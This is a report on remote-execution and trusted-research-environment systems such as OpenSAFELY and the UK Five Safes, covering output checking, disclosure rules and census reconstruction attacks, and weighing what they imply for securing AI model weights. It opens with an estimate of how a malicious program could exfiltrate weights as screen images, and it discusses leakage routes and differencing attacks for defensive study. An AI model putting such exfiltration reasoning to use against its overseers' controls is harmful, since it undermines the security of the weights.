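When researchers connect from home, a computer they control can record its own display. A malicious program on the server could encode weights as coloured pixels, and an ordinary high-definition image holds about 6 megabytes. At ten perfectly recorded images a second, a terabyte would leave in under five hours. Compression and a slow connection might cut the rate to a hundredth of that, but the copy would still be complete in less than three weeks. RAND's proposed cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow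 one such image about every 15 hours, which is too slow for remote desktop work.

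## OpenSAFELY and analysis written on dummy patient data

OpenSAFELY applies remote execution to the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold a medical history for almost everyone in England. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built it in 2020 to study COVID-19. Researchers write their programs using randomly generated dummy patient data, then submit the programs to run on the real records. The team publishes a log of every run and, eventually, the code behind it.

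### Why the records stay with the suppliers

TPP and EMIS (since renamed Optum) are the two largest suppliers of GP record systems and keep the records in their own data centres. Earlier schemes tried to copy health records into a central database and distribute them from there. According to the Bennett Institute, this worried the public so much that 3 million people opted out of having their records used in research. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy group medConfidential also objected to earlier plans to analyse GP data nationally.

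The Oxford team left the records where they were and installed its software beside them. It worked on behalf of NHS England, which oversees the health service and decides who may use the platform. The Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY?* (2020) gives the reasons as privacy, security, low cost and nearly live data. Live data mattered a great deal in a pandemic because a copied file is out of date almost immediately. The platform started with the records of 24 million people and later covered about 58 million. All three objectors wrote to the health secretary in support of it.

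Researchers' programs run on records without names, addresses or dates of birth. OpenSAFELY's team considers this weak protection, because a few published facts could identify a celebrity's record as easily as they did William Weld's. The platform therefore sorts data into four levels, and researchers can see only the last, which holds aggregated results and the logs of their own programs, as OpenSAFELY's *Security levels* explains. A small number of the platform's own developers have had access to the patient-level tables, under contracts with NHS England, because they need it to build the tools. A similar system for model weights would probably also need to give a few developers direct access.

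### One study from start to finish

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know how many adults of each age received atorvastatin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, in 2025. She can start on her own computer before applying for anything, because the tools and their documentation are public.

Her first task is the dataset definition, which sets out the facts she needs about each patient. She writes it in ehrQL, short for Electronic Health Records Query Language and pronounced to rhyme with "circle". The central lines could look like this:

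```
rx = medications.where(medications.dmd_code.is_in(atorvastatin))
rx = rx.where(rx.date.is_on_or_between("2025-01-01", "2025-12-31"))
dataset.age = patients.age_on("2025-12-31")
dataset.first_rx = rx.sort_by(rx.date).first_for_patient().date
dataset.rx_count = rx.count_for_patient()
```

Here "atorvastatin" stands for a codelist, the set of codes that identify the drug in GP records. The first two lines pick out prescriptions with those codes in 2025. The other three define each patient's age, date of first prescription and number of prescriptions. The complete file also loads the tables and restricts the study to adults.

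Each patient gets exactly one row in the extracted file. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) illustrates this with the same drug. A patient with prescriptions in January, June and August becomes a single row with the first date, the last date and a count of 3. Analysts used to whole tables of events find this awkward at first, but it makes them decide which facts they need and keeps the rest out of the file.

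OpenSAFELY's query language, ehrQL, is deliberately narrower than SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The Bennett Institute's *Why ehrQL* (2023) explains that researchers use it only to extract the data they need, then analyse that data in R, Python or Stata. OpenSAFELY therefore restricts how researchers extract data but leaves them fairly free once they have their one row per patient. Australia's DataAnalyser applies somewhat similar restrictions to everything its users do.

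When the epidemiologist runs the definition at home, ehrQL fills the columns with dummy data. The same command produces real data when it runs in the secure environment, according to OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition*. The software invents the dummy patients from the definition and the format of each column. They can be unrealistic, and one might be a 19-year-old with eleven prescriptions for atorvastatin, but they are good enough for checking that a program counts correctly. The dummy data can't leak real records because the software doesn't use any to generate them. The Census Bureau could not assume this of its synthetic files, which it modelled on real ones.

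She then writes a short Stata program that counts the patients in each age group, and lists both steps in a file called project.yaml. After a line giving the version of the format, it reads:

```
actions:
  extract:
    run: ehrql:v1 generate-dataset analysis/statins.py --output output/patients.csv.gz
    outputs:
      highly_sensitive:
        patients: output/patients.csv.gz
  count:
    run: stata-mp:v1 analysis/by_age.do
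    needs: [extract]
    outputs:
      moderately_sensitive:
        table: output/by_age.csv
```

The "needs" line makes the server extract the data before it counts anything. The two sensitivity labels determine what she can see. Her Stata program can read the highly sensitive file, which has a row for each patient, but she can't open it. She can open the moderately sensitive file, which should contain only aggregates. OpenSAFELY's *The project pipeline* warns that the server does not save any output without a label.

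The researcher keeps the code on GitHub, which runs the whole pipeline on dummy data each time she proposes a change to the main version. She can run the same test on her own computer, in a container with the same software versions as the server. This avoids most of the missing-software failures that delayed validation at the Census Bureau.

Once NHS England has approved a researcher's project, she logs in to a website, selects the steps she wants to run and submits them. The server does the rest automatically. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, it creates an empty temporary folder, copies her code into it from GitHub, runs the job in a container, saves the labelled files and a log, and then deletes the folder.

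She views the table in Airlock, a web application that she opens on a remote desktop inside the secure environment. If she sees that she should have grouped the ages differently, she can change the code and run it again without a checker having to review the first table. JoSuA's internal mode saves staff time in the same way.

To take a table out, she applies the disclosure rules herself, explains what the file shows and why she needs it, and submits a request. The Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) says two people then review the request independently. They have formal training in output checking but no direct access to the raw data. They mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Once both approve the table, it moves to the jobs site, where her close collaborators can see it. She needs NHS England's permission to publish it.

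Most output checks take under 30 minutes, and the team has completed most requests in under seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Requests therefore probably spend most of that time in a queue. A week is tolerable for a finished table but would be very slow for someone who needed a released result before deciding what to try next.

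### The rules for small counts

OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* sets rules that require little judgement. Researchers remove every count of seven or fewer patients, round the remaining counts to the nearest five, and calculate totals from the rounded figures, so that nobody can recover a missing count by subtraction. If 6 patients under 30 and 133 patients in their thirties received a drug, the table shows "[REDACTED]" and 135.

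The threshold used to be five. The team raised it in September 2023, when it also made rounding compulsory, according to OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023). With the old threshold, rounding would have protected some small counts poorly:

| Published count | Possible true counts, threshold of five | Possible true counts, threshold of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 or 7 | Never published |
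| 10 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |
| 15 | 13 to 17 | 13 to 17 |

Counts of 3, 4 and 5 also round to 5, but the researcher would already have removed them, so a published 5 could only have meant 6 or 7. Now every published count above zero has five possible true values. Zeros can usually stay, although they sometimes reveal more than a small count would. For example, a table showing that no man in a certain age group used condoms discloses something about every man in that group.

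Missing counts are a nuisance in survival curves and some rates, where later calculations need a number at every step. For these the team suggests replacing any count x above zero with

6 × ⌈x / 6⌉ − 3

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Counts from 1 to 6 become 3, counts from 7 to 12 become 9, and zero stays zero. The documentation describes this as unbiased, which is very nearly true. The average of the whole numbers from 1 to 6 is 3.5, so the replacements are typically half a patient too low.

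Rounding also makes differencing harder. In an example from the documentation, 8 people aged 21 to 30 have heart disease and 7 of them are men, which reveals that one woman has it. Under the current rules, the 8 is rounded to 10 and the 7 is withheld. Rounding protects people less well against someone who can choose two groups that differ by a single known person. If 22 people have a condition in the group without that person and 23 in the group with them, the published figure rises from 20 to 25, which proves that the person has the condition. This happens for one starting count in five. The random noise planned for the US tax server would leave an attacker unsure even in these cases.

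According to the documentation, rounding saves checkers from comparing successive versions of a report. That is reasonable where differences arise by accident, but rounding would not stop someone who was deliberately looking for the boundaries. As a separate precaution for similar studies, a researcher who wants to rerun an analysis with one extra diagnosis code may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices to obscure the difference.

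OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) forbids the release of any result that could identify a doctor, a practice, or a local authority or smaller area, and asks researchers not to request excessive amounts of output. The *Permitted Methods Policy* rules out neural networks, random forests and most other machine learning unless the OpenSAFELY team grants an exception. Its reasons include the computing resources these methods need and the difficulty of checking their outputs. The policy also bars users from importing data. Without that ban, a user could upload a list of acquaintances' hospital visits and have the server look for matching patients.

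### What dummy data fail to reveal

Dummy data can show that a program runs, but they are poor evidence that it is correct. In the atorvastatin study, prescriptions in the dummy data would not rise realistically with age, so the epidemiologist could label her age groups in the wrong order and see nothing odd in the results.

OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* lists other gaps. The software makes up diagnosis codes that have a valid format but may not exist, so a program that searches the extracted file for a real diagnosis finds nobody. Dummy patients show no link between obesity and diabetes. Their addresses have sensible dates, whereas a real record can show somebody moving into a house before being born. Real records also contain missing values and typing errors, and OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* advises researchers to prepare for these even if none appear in testing.

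The team has made the generator more realistic in some respects. OpenSAFELY's *Context added to dummy data generation for several tables in ehrQL* describes an update that made it put related dates in chronological order. This probably spares researchers some meaningless errors, but it also makes the dummy data tidier than the real records. Researchers who want a harder test can supply their own dummy tables with deliberate mistakes.

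If a program works on dummy data but fails on the real data, the researcher reads the log in Airlock, tries to reproduce the fault on dummy data, corrects the code and resubmits it. The pipeline skips steps whose outputs already exist, so she need not repeat a long extraction to fix a table. Seb Bacon, the platform's chief technology officer, took questions about debugging after a talk to research software engineers, and the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* give the answer as "Not harder, slower". Debugging this way relies more on unit tests, which check that each part of a program gives the right answer in a case where the programmer already knows it.

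A program that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer is harder to notice. The same notes recommend the usual methods, such as having two people write the code separately and cross-tabulating the results, and warn that looking at raw values can give false reassurance. That warning is fair for a database with more than 70 billion rows, because nobody can read more than a tiny sample of them. Still, people who look at raw data often spot mistakes they had not thought to test for. One questioner at the talk argued that patient data are so messy that researchers need to examine individual events to judge the data's quality.

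Both methods would miss some errors. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a group of GPs who advise NHS England reviewed a proposal to measure palliative care. The GPs pointed out that practices had recently stopped being paid to keep registers of palliative patients, so a fall in recorded care might not mean a fall in care. A researcher could read thousands of rows without learning this. OpenSAFELY also pairs each new user with an experienced one, called a co-pilot, who gives intensive help at first and gradually less.

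Like Stanley and Totty, the Bennett Institute sees an advantage in keeping researchers at a distance from the data, because this discourages them from changing an analysis halfway through in response to what they find.

### What researchers can still see

OpenSAFELY researchers do not browse patient records, but they can see more than the published results. In Airlock, an epidemiologist may see a table before anyone has checked it, including any count of one. In its short descriptions of itself, OpenSAFELY tends to say that researchers never see patient data.

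Patient data can also leak through the logs. A researcher debugging a program may have it print a few rows, which then appear in the log. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) reports that since December 2025 Airlock has shown users only the last 10 kilobytes of each log. At 50 characters a row, that would still be enough for about 200 patients. The cap limits the harm from a careless print command, but it does not stop someone from running many jobs and reading a little of the data each time.

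Researchers also label their own files. The pipeline accepts wildcards, so one entry can cover every table whose name matches a pattern, and the documentation warns users to make sure no patient-level file matches it too. A dishonest researcher could mislabel such a file deliberately. Airlock automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, but a small table of patients looks much like any other small table. The two checkers would presumably refuse to release it, but the researcher could already have read it on the screen.

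The OpenSAFELY team relies on a user agreement to cover these cases. Users must be in the United Kingdom when they view unchecked results, and they may not copy them, write them down or share their screens. Two colleagues may discuss an unchecked result by phone only if each has logged in separately and is looking at it. The whole research team can lose access over a breach, and some breaches are criminal offences. Like a census data centre, the platform depends on researchers' honesty at this stage, but its users have seen much less that they could disclose.

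### What the public log achieves

Anyone can see on the jobs site which project ran a program, who requested it and when. According to the text reproduced by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the legal directions for the current service also say that NHS England should publish the code for each query, the approved outputs, their purpose and the names of the people leading the analysis. The team can publish the code without endangering patients because researchers wrote it on dummy data.

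Researchers can keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but must publish it when they share the results or 12 months after it ran on real data, whichever comes first. An outsider might therefore learn only a year later that a program had selected one unusual patient. By then, what the researcher had seen could not be undone, and she might have written the code so that its purpose was hard to recognise.

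The log is therefore better at deterring misuse than at blocking it. A researcher who misuses the data leaves a dated record under her own name, which matters much more to someone with a career to lose than to an intruder using her account. The log also deters misuse only if somebody reads it. NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) describes the public code as an important safeguard but does not mention anyone whose job is to review it. An AI laboratory could give its security staff that job without making the code public.

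The benefits for research quality are easier to see. Other scientists can examine every version of the code that ran and find out how many analyses came before the published one. In most fields, they have to rely on the researcher's account of this.

### Opening the service beyond COVID-19

By spring 2026 analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and produced over 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* reported 181 projects about a year earlier. That growth is well below the around 50 projects a year envisaged in NHS England's November 2023 contract, according to minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2024). The most likely reason is a legal restriction that until recently limited the platform to COVID-19 research. Minutes from January 2026 published by OpenSAFELY (2026) record reduced demand under that restriction.

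In June 2025 the health secretary issued pilot directions that allow research on any health topic. The pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it (Gray, 2025, *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025*). By January 2026, more than 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the new service. Applications opened in February at £25,000 per project, and the Bennett Institute promised decisions by the end of May (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). The schedule seems to have slipped, because the GPs' advisory group was still reviewing applications in August. At its August meeting, the group supported the palliative care study and projects on bowel cancer tests, blood-thinning drugs and vaccines.

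As of January 2026, researchers had also temporarily lost access to the records that Optum holds, because Optum and NHS England had not yet agreed on funding. The platform therefore covered far fewer people than the 58 million it had once reached. NHS England then signed a first contract with Optum to rebuild the service in Optum's system. The contract is worth £2.27 million including tax, for work lasting until December 2026, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). When data stay with the organisation that holds them, researchers need its continuing cooperation as well as its permission. An AI laboratory that ran such a system on its own servers would mostly avoid this problem, but an outside evaluator who depended on the laboratory would not.

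The team has also tried its methods on records from schools in England, but found that ehrQL was not yet worth the effort there. The structure of GP records has barely changed in years, whereas the schools' database was still changing as more schools joined. The Bennett Institute's *What we learned when we took OpenSAFELY from GP data to schools* (2026) explains that the pilot therefore used a simpler tool based on SQL. Checkpoints from one training run normally share the same structure, so a laboratory could build tools for the first and reuse them on the rest. It might have to rebuild those tools for a new architecture.

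## The Five Safes and output checking in UK trusted research environments

Trusted research environments (TREs) are controlled computing environments where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that may not leave. In most UK TREs, unlike in OpenSAFELY, researchers log in to a remote desktop and work directly on the real records. Staff then check any results a researcher wants to take out. Most TREs explain and justify this arrangement with a framework called the Five Safes.

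### From a security model to a statute

In early 2003 the board of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a plan for a "virtual" research data centre, where academics could analyse confidential microdata. Green and Ritchie write in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (2023) that the plan came with a scheme dividing the problem into projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 the ONS had added a fifth heading, data, so that the scheme could also describe the files the ONS published openly. At first people called the scheme the ONS security model, or the VML security model after the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, the ONS's secure facility. According to *Using the Five Safes*, the present name came in the early 2010s from Statistics New Zealand, whose data lab was also the earliest adopter.

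The law changed more slowly. In 2002 a 1947 act still governed access to the ONS's business data. Its drafters had imagined no use for the data except published totals, so each new kind of access needed long legal negotiations. A 2007 act created the status of "approved researcher". The Digital Economy Act 2017 put most of the framework into law, with separate accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs under the UK Statistics Authority. Data has no separate accreditation because the right amount of detail depends on the other four.

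### Five questions and no pass marks

Each heading stands for a question a data holder should ask before giving access. The controls below are typical of a UK environment, and several come from the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*.

| Heading | Question | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The data holder reviews each project's purpose, legal basis and ethical approval |
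| Safe people | Will these researchers handle the data properly? | Researchers take an accredited course and sign an agreement |
| Safe settings | How far does the environment prevent misuse? | Users cannot copy files out of the remote desktop |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Staff remove names and supply only the variables the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | Trained staff check every result before release |

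Green and Ritchie describe the Five Safes as scales that a data holder can adjust, although some organisations have taken the word "safe" to mean five tests that a project must pass. Suppose an agency offers one survey in three forms. For an open file on the internet, it controls only the data, so it has to anonymise them fully. For a file that licensed users download, it can keep somewhat more detail because it knows who they are. In a secure facility, it may need to remove only direct identifiers, since it also vets the project, trains the researcher, isolates the computer and checks the results. If the data had to be safe by themselves in every case, the secure facility could offer no more detail than the open file.

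Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, judge that the US Census Bureau controls people and settings more tightly in a research data centre than in its synthetic data service, but controls the data less tightly. They rate control over outputs as high in both. According to Humpherson, in *the success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model of data access*, senior staff at the ONS compare the Five Safes to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders that balances the sound of a stereo.

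### Working on the real records

A researcher in a typical UK environment opens a file with a row for each person and can do almost anything with it except take it out. If a patient's weight looks impossible, she can read the rest of that patient's record to find out why. She can fit fifty models in an afternoon without anyone reviewing her code before it runs. When she has a table she wants to publish, she saves it in a designated folder and asks staff to release it. They check the table and send it to her ordinary computer.

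Under remote execution, a person or program usually has to check each result before the researcher sees it. On a remote desktop, staff check only the results she wants to keep, so they have far fewer to check. LISSY processed 73,000 jobs in 2018, according to Alves and Ritchie's *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, while the ONS laboratory received about 2,500 release requests a year at its busiest. The comparison is rough because the two services had different users and one request can contain many results, but it helps to explain why human checking is practical in TREs.

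Researchers have less freedom to change their research question. Humpherson, who heads the UK's statistics regulator, gives the example of a researcher looking for a link between wealth and health. She may have to name the variables she needs before she knows which ones matter, and then apply again if she chose badly. Felix Ritchie, an economist who has written much of the literature on the Five Safes, told him that this encourages researchers to request as much data as possible at the start. Humpherson tentatively suggests approving broad research programmes instead of narrow projects. Broad approval would matter even more to AI researchers exploring an unfamiliar checkpoint, who often cannot say in advance which layers or activations they will need.

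### What checkers look for

The simplest test is a threshold, the minimum number of people or firms a statistic must be based on. Textbooks use three, because if only two firms make up a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Most organisations now use five or ten, which allows for mistakes and makes differencing harder, according to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023).

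A total can meet the threshold and still describe mainly one contributor, a problem known as dominance. Suppose that twelve firms in a region have combined sales of £100 million. The largest sells £85 million, the second £8 million and the other ten £7 million between them. The second firm can subtract its own sales from the published total and get £92 million, which is only 8% above its rival's true figure. Checkers use two common tests for this:

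- The NK rule limits the share held by the N largest contributors. With N = 2 and K = 90%, the total fails because the top two firms hold 93%.
- The p% rule requires the small contributors together to amount to at least p% of the largest. With p = 10 the total fails again, since £7 million is only about 8% of £85 million.

Dominance is hard to notice because the published total does not show it, so a checker usually has to go back to the underlying records.

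Other tables disclose facts without containing any small number. In an invented example from Alves and Ritchie, a table shows that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a certain genetic marker, so the reader can work out that two men have it. In another, all 20 diabetic men have a body mass index above 25, so anyone who knows that a particular man is in the group learns that he is overweight. This is called class disclosure, and a higher threshold does not prevent it. Checkers have to use judgement because some universal facts are harmless, such as a table showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent.

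To save time, checkers also sort statistics into "safe" and "unsafe" types. Frequency tables, averages, medians and maximums count as unsafe, so the researcher has to show that each one reveals nothing confidential. Regression coefficients and standard deviations count as safe, and staff release them unless they can point to a specific problem. For regressions, they mainly check that the residual degrees of freedom (observations minus estimated coefficients) meet a minimum, usually ten.

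That test would miss the saturated regression described in the discussion of LISSY, which revealed a lone nurse's wage. A regression on 1,000 nurses with 200 combinations of town, age and occupation has 800 degrees of freedom, far above the minimum, even if one combination contains only her. Ritchie considers saturation a likely problem only in models with one or two yes-or-no variables. This is reasonable if researchers choose their models for scientific reasons, but someone who wanted the nurse's wage would choose a saturated model on purpose.

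### Rules and rules of thumb

Rules-based checking releases a result if it meets every rule and withholds it otherwise. This is easy to explain and automate. Norway's microdata.no, an online service for analysing official records, automates every release decision. Its rules are strict (the starting threshold for tables is 1,000 observations), but users like it because they get an answer immediately.

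Any fixed threshold is a compromise between protecting people and allowing useful research. Adding rules for special cases soon becomes unmanageable. Alves and Ritchie cite an attempt that turned a clear 17-word threshold rule into a vague 47-word one that needed a specialist to interpret it.

The ONS therefore developed principles-based checking, in which the threshold is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing about anyone, its detail is important to her work, and she rarely makes such requests. The checker can also refuse a result that meets the threshold, such as the table of diabetic men. Because exceptions are possible, the normal threshold can be high, and ten is common. Researchers and checkers both need training. A researcher who regularly submits untidy or excessive output may have her requests moved to the back of the queue.

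Many facilities that claim to follow strict rules bend them informally. Alves and Ritchie object that nobody then knows in advance which requests will need an expert, though they grant that this may be the most cost-effective arrangement for a facility with few requests. They argue that principles-based checking is safer and cheaper than fixed rules. Their safety argument is convincing for honest mistakes, because a trained person can catch problems the rules don't cover. It is weaker for dishonest researchers, who can argue for an exception. Their evidence on cost is thin and comes largely from conversations with people who ran such facilities.

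*Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, notes that rules also work well for remote job services such as LISSY and microdata.no. An AI laboratory that adopted remote execution would probably start with fixed rules too, at least for operations its researchers repeat thousands of times.

### How long checking takes and how well it works

Checkers are usually employees of the facility. Alves and Ritchie estimate from experience that 80% to 90% of requests are routine enough that software or staff with little training could handle them. Another 10% to 20%, such as tables with counts below the threshold, need someone who understands the data. Only 1% or 2% involve a type of result that the team has never seen, and these need a statistician and a new guideline.

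At its peak the ONS laboratory received about ten requests per working day. The one person on duty as checker aimed to spend no more than half an hour a day on checking, and staff generally met that target. This allowed about three minutes per request, which typically contained several regressions and a couple of tables. Staff at Germany's Institute for Employment Research took 16 minutes per job, and most OpenSAFELY checks take up to half an hour. The ONS was able to check so quickly because it set cautious thresholds, barely examined "safe" statistics and trained researchers to submit tidy work.

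There is much less evidence on accuracy. The laboratory employed around twenty checkers over seven years and found only slight differences between them. When five checkers happened to see the same researcher's output, all five reached the same opinion. Staff refused perhaps 5% of requests, although nobody kept a count, and they sent fewer than five of more than 800 researchers back for retraining. None of these figures measures how often checkers approved output that should have stayed inside. A facility could estimate this by planting disclosive results among the genuine ones and counting how many got through. An AI laboratory could do the same before relying on human review.

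Checking is also hard to expand. DARE UK, a programme that funds infrastructure for sensitive data, warned in 2022 that a shortage of staff for this work was holding back wider use of TREs.

### Automating the routine checks

DARE UK funded a project called SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, to reduce this burden. Its main tool, ACRO, runs the standard tests as the researcher works. Preen, Albashir and colleagues, in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, explain that she writes her usual command and puts "acro" in front of it. In Python, a table of average grant income by year and type of grant looks like this:

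```
acro.crosstab(df.year, df.grant_type,
              values=df.inc_grants, aggfunc="mean")
```

ACRO builds the table, then applies a threshold of ten and both dominance tests to each cell. With automatic suppression on, it blanks 7 of the 24 cells in this example and lists the reasons. Six are below the threshold, and the seventh fails the p% rule. The researcher can merge categories and try again, or request an exception and explain why. Each environment can set its own limits in a configuration file. The R and Stata versions use the same tests.

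When the researcher has finished, ACRO saves her results with a report on each one. Checkers open them in the SACRO Viewer, which the OpenSAFELY team designed. It highlights failing cells in red and records every decision. A "pass" means only that a result has met the minimum tests, so a person still decides whether to release it. The viewer also displays results that ACRO cannot test.

ACRO examines each result separately and therefore cannot detect differencing. Ritchie gives the example of a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each average by its number of people and subtracting gives the missing person's earnings:

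16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000

Both averages would pass ACRO's default tests, as long as nobody else in the village earns an extreme amount. The developers are working on ways to flag such pairs and also plan a minimum group size for regressions on categories, which should catch cases like the lone nurse.

Organisations deploying the tools include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. Preen and colleagues give no figures for time saved or disclosures missed, so the benefits are plausible but unmeasured. Trained machine-learning models need different tests from those used for tables.

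### The argument over measuring safety

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, argue that the Five Safes let an organisation call data safe without measuring anything. They contrast this with cryptography, where engineers choose a key length based on the attacker's power and how long the secret must last. The framework sets no such standard, and it does not favour strong technical protection, such as differential privacy, over weaker methods that attackers have already defeated.

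They also reject the graphic equaliser as a metaphor and propose a house of cards instead. If the data holder misjudges a researcher, her project description may be false and the agreement she signed worthless. She could also get records out of a remote desktop by recording the screen and extracting them with software. Intelligence agencies vet their staff much more thoroughly than universities do, and some staff have still betrayed them. An ordinary researcher might also look up a neighbour out of curiosity if she thought nobody would notice.

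Green and Ritchie reply that this criticism misrepresents the framework, which never treated "safe" as an absolute standard. They accept that it can become a box-ticking exercise, and call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. But they defend the absence of a risk score, because the merits of a project and the strength of a firewall can't be measured in a common unit. The effects of the safeguards also depend on one another, since good software prevents some user mistakes and good training makes the software more effective. Even a calculated probability of re-identification rests on guesses about the attacker's motives, time and existing knowledge, so a precise number would give false confidence.

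This answers the complaint about measurement well, but not the complaint that the five headings depend on one another. Green and Ritchie themselves insist that they do, which is close to what Culnane and colleagues say. Ritchie's guide tells checkers not to look for researchers who falsify results to smuggle data out, partly because they "probably can't" detect it, and relies on the selection of researchers to prevent this. Output checking in a TRE is therefore a defence against accidents, and a facility that admits someone determined to steal data has little else to stop them.

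The guide also advises checkers to assume that a result is harmless unless they can describe a plausible chain of events leading to disclosure. Ritchie argues that otherwise people can keep inventing remote possibilities and nothing gets released. This assumption is sensible for a table of wages and ages, because few people would go to much trouble to identify one high earner. It would be a poor starting assumption for model weights, which are valuable enough for a skilled attacker to work through the remote possibilities one by one.

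Bailie and Gong propose avoiding the measurement problem by treating the Five Safes as a description of socially appropriate data sharing instead of a model of risk. A statistical office could then survey the public about which uses they accept. That may suit census records, because the people described have a legitimate say in how the records are used, but a laboratory could not use such a survey to determine whether its checkpoint is secure.

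## The reconstruction of the 2010 US census from its published tables

Output checkers and tools such as ACRO examine results one at a time, but an attacker can combine them. The US Census Bureau has tested how much combined results can reveal by trying to rebuild its confidential records of the 2010 census from tables it had already published.

### Subtracting one safe table from another

In the earlier example of a village with one very high earner, a single researcher produced both averages. The same subtraction works when the averages come from separate projects. Suppose that one project reports an average income of $31,000 for the ten residents of a street. Another project studies only people who have lived there for at least a year, which leaves out one newcomer, and reports an average of $30,000 for the other nine. Anyone who has both reports can work out what the newcomer earns:

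10 × $31,000 − 9 × $30,000 = $310,000 − $270,000 = $40,000

A checker who sees one of these averages has no reason to refuse it unless she knows about the other. She often won't, because the projects may have different checkers, finish years apart or use copies of the same records held by different organisations. Nobody can withdraw a published result, so attackers have more and more figures to combine. Because of this problem, called cumulative disclosure, the safety of a new result depends on everything already released.

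Comparing every new result with each earlier one would still not be enough. Suppose that three published totals cover the incomes of Ann and Bob ($70,000), Bob and Carol ($90,000), and Ann and Carol ($80,000). Subtracting one total from another gives only the difference between two people's incomes. But the three totals together count everyone twice and add up to $240,000, so the three people earn $120,000 between them. Subtracting Ann and Bob's $70,000 leaves $50,000 for Carol. Real tables cover larger groups, but the algebra is the same, with each published figure an equation and each confidential value an unknown. The many results that a laboratory might release about one model's weights raise the same concern. Thirty results can be combined in more than a billion ways, of which only 435 are pairs.

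### How many answers are too many

A data holder could try to spoil these equations by making every answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that small errors do not help if an attacker gets enough answers. They imagined a database of n people in which each person i has a secret value bᵢ, which might be 1 for someone with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. The attacker may choose any group S and ask how many of its members have the condition:

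q(S) = Σ bᵢ, summed over everyone in S

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who asks about every possible group of people, and a data holder whose answers may each be wrong by up to E. If the attacker finds any list of guesses, one per person, that fits all the answers to within E, that list is wrong about at most 4E people.

Suppose there are 100 people, the errors are at most 5, and the attacker's list wrongly marks 11 people with diabetes as healthy. Since she asked about every group, she asked about exactly these 11. The true count is 11, so the answer she received was at least 6. Her list implies a count of 0, more than 5 away from that answer, so she would already have rejected the list. The same reasoning rules out a list that marks 11 healthy people as diabetic. She can therefore make at most ten mistakes of each kind,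 so at least 80 of her 100 guesses are right, whichever errors the data holder chose.

Nobody could really ask about every group, because 100 people form about 10³⁰ of them. Dinur and Nissim therefore also gave a practical attack, in which the number of questions is only a modest multiple of n and the attacker picks the groups at random. With high probability,

number of wrong guesses ≤ c × E²

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. A computer can find the guesses quickly with linear programming, a standard way of solving large sets of inequalities. If a database covers 10,000 people and every answer is within 10 of the truth, the attacker makes at most about 100c mistakes. The bound becomes useless to her only when E approaches the square root of n, which is 100 here. In words, too many answers that are too accurate allow an attacker to rebuild most of a database.

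Cohen and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to pick people by name, because counts of people with combinations of ordinary traits, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can be varied enough for the attack to work. They also warn that errors larger than √n do not guarantee privacy. If an office published exact statistics about a randomly chosen half of its records, its estimates for the whole population would have errors that large, but everyone in the chosen half would be exposed.

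### Rebuilding the census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each of the 309 million people it counted. Before making the tables, it swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere. Even after swapping, it considered the records too risky to release in full, so its public microdata covered only a 10% sample and gave no location smaller than an area of 100,000 people. It relied on swapping and aggregation to protect confidentiality in the tables, many of which covered single census blocks, including some with one resident.

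*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tables were safer. The team, mostly current and former Bureau staff, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, containing about 5 billion statistics. They tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident, whose record can be reconstructed by combining three tables. One table shows that the resident is White, another that the block's White resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that nobody there is Hispanic.

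Larger blocks need a computer. For every combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, the program has an unknown whole number x, the number of residents with that combination. Each published count then becomes an equation. If a table shows four White residents, for example,

Σ x(sex, age, White, ethnicity) = 4

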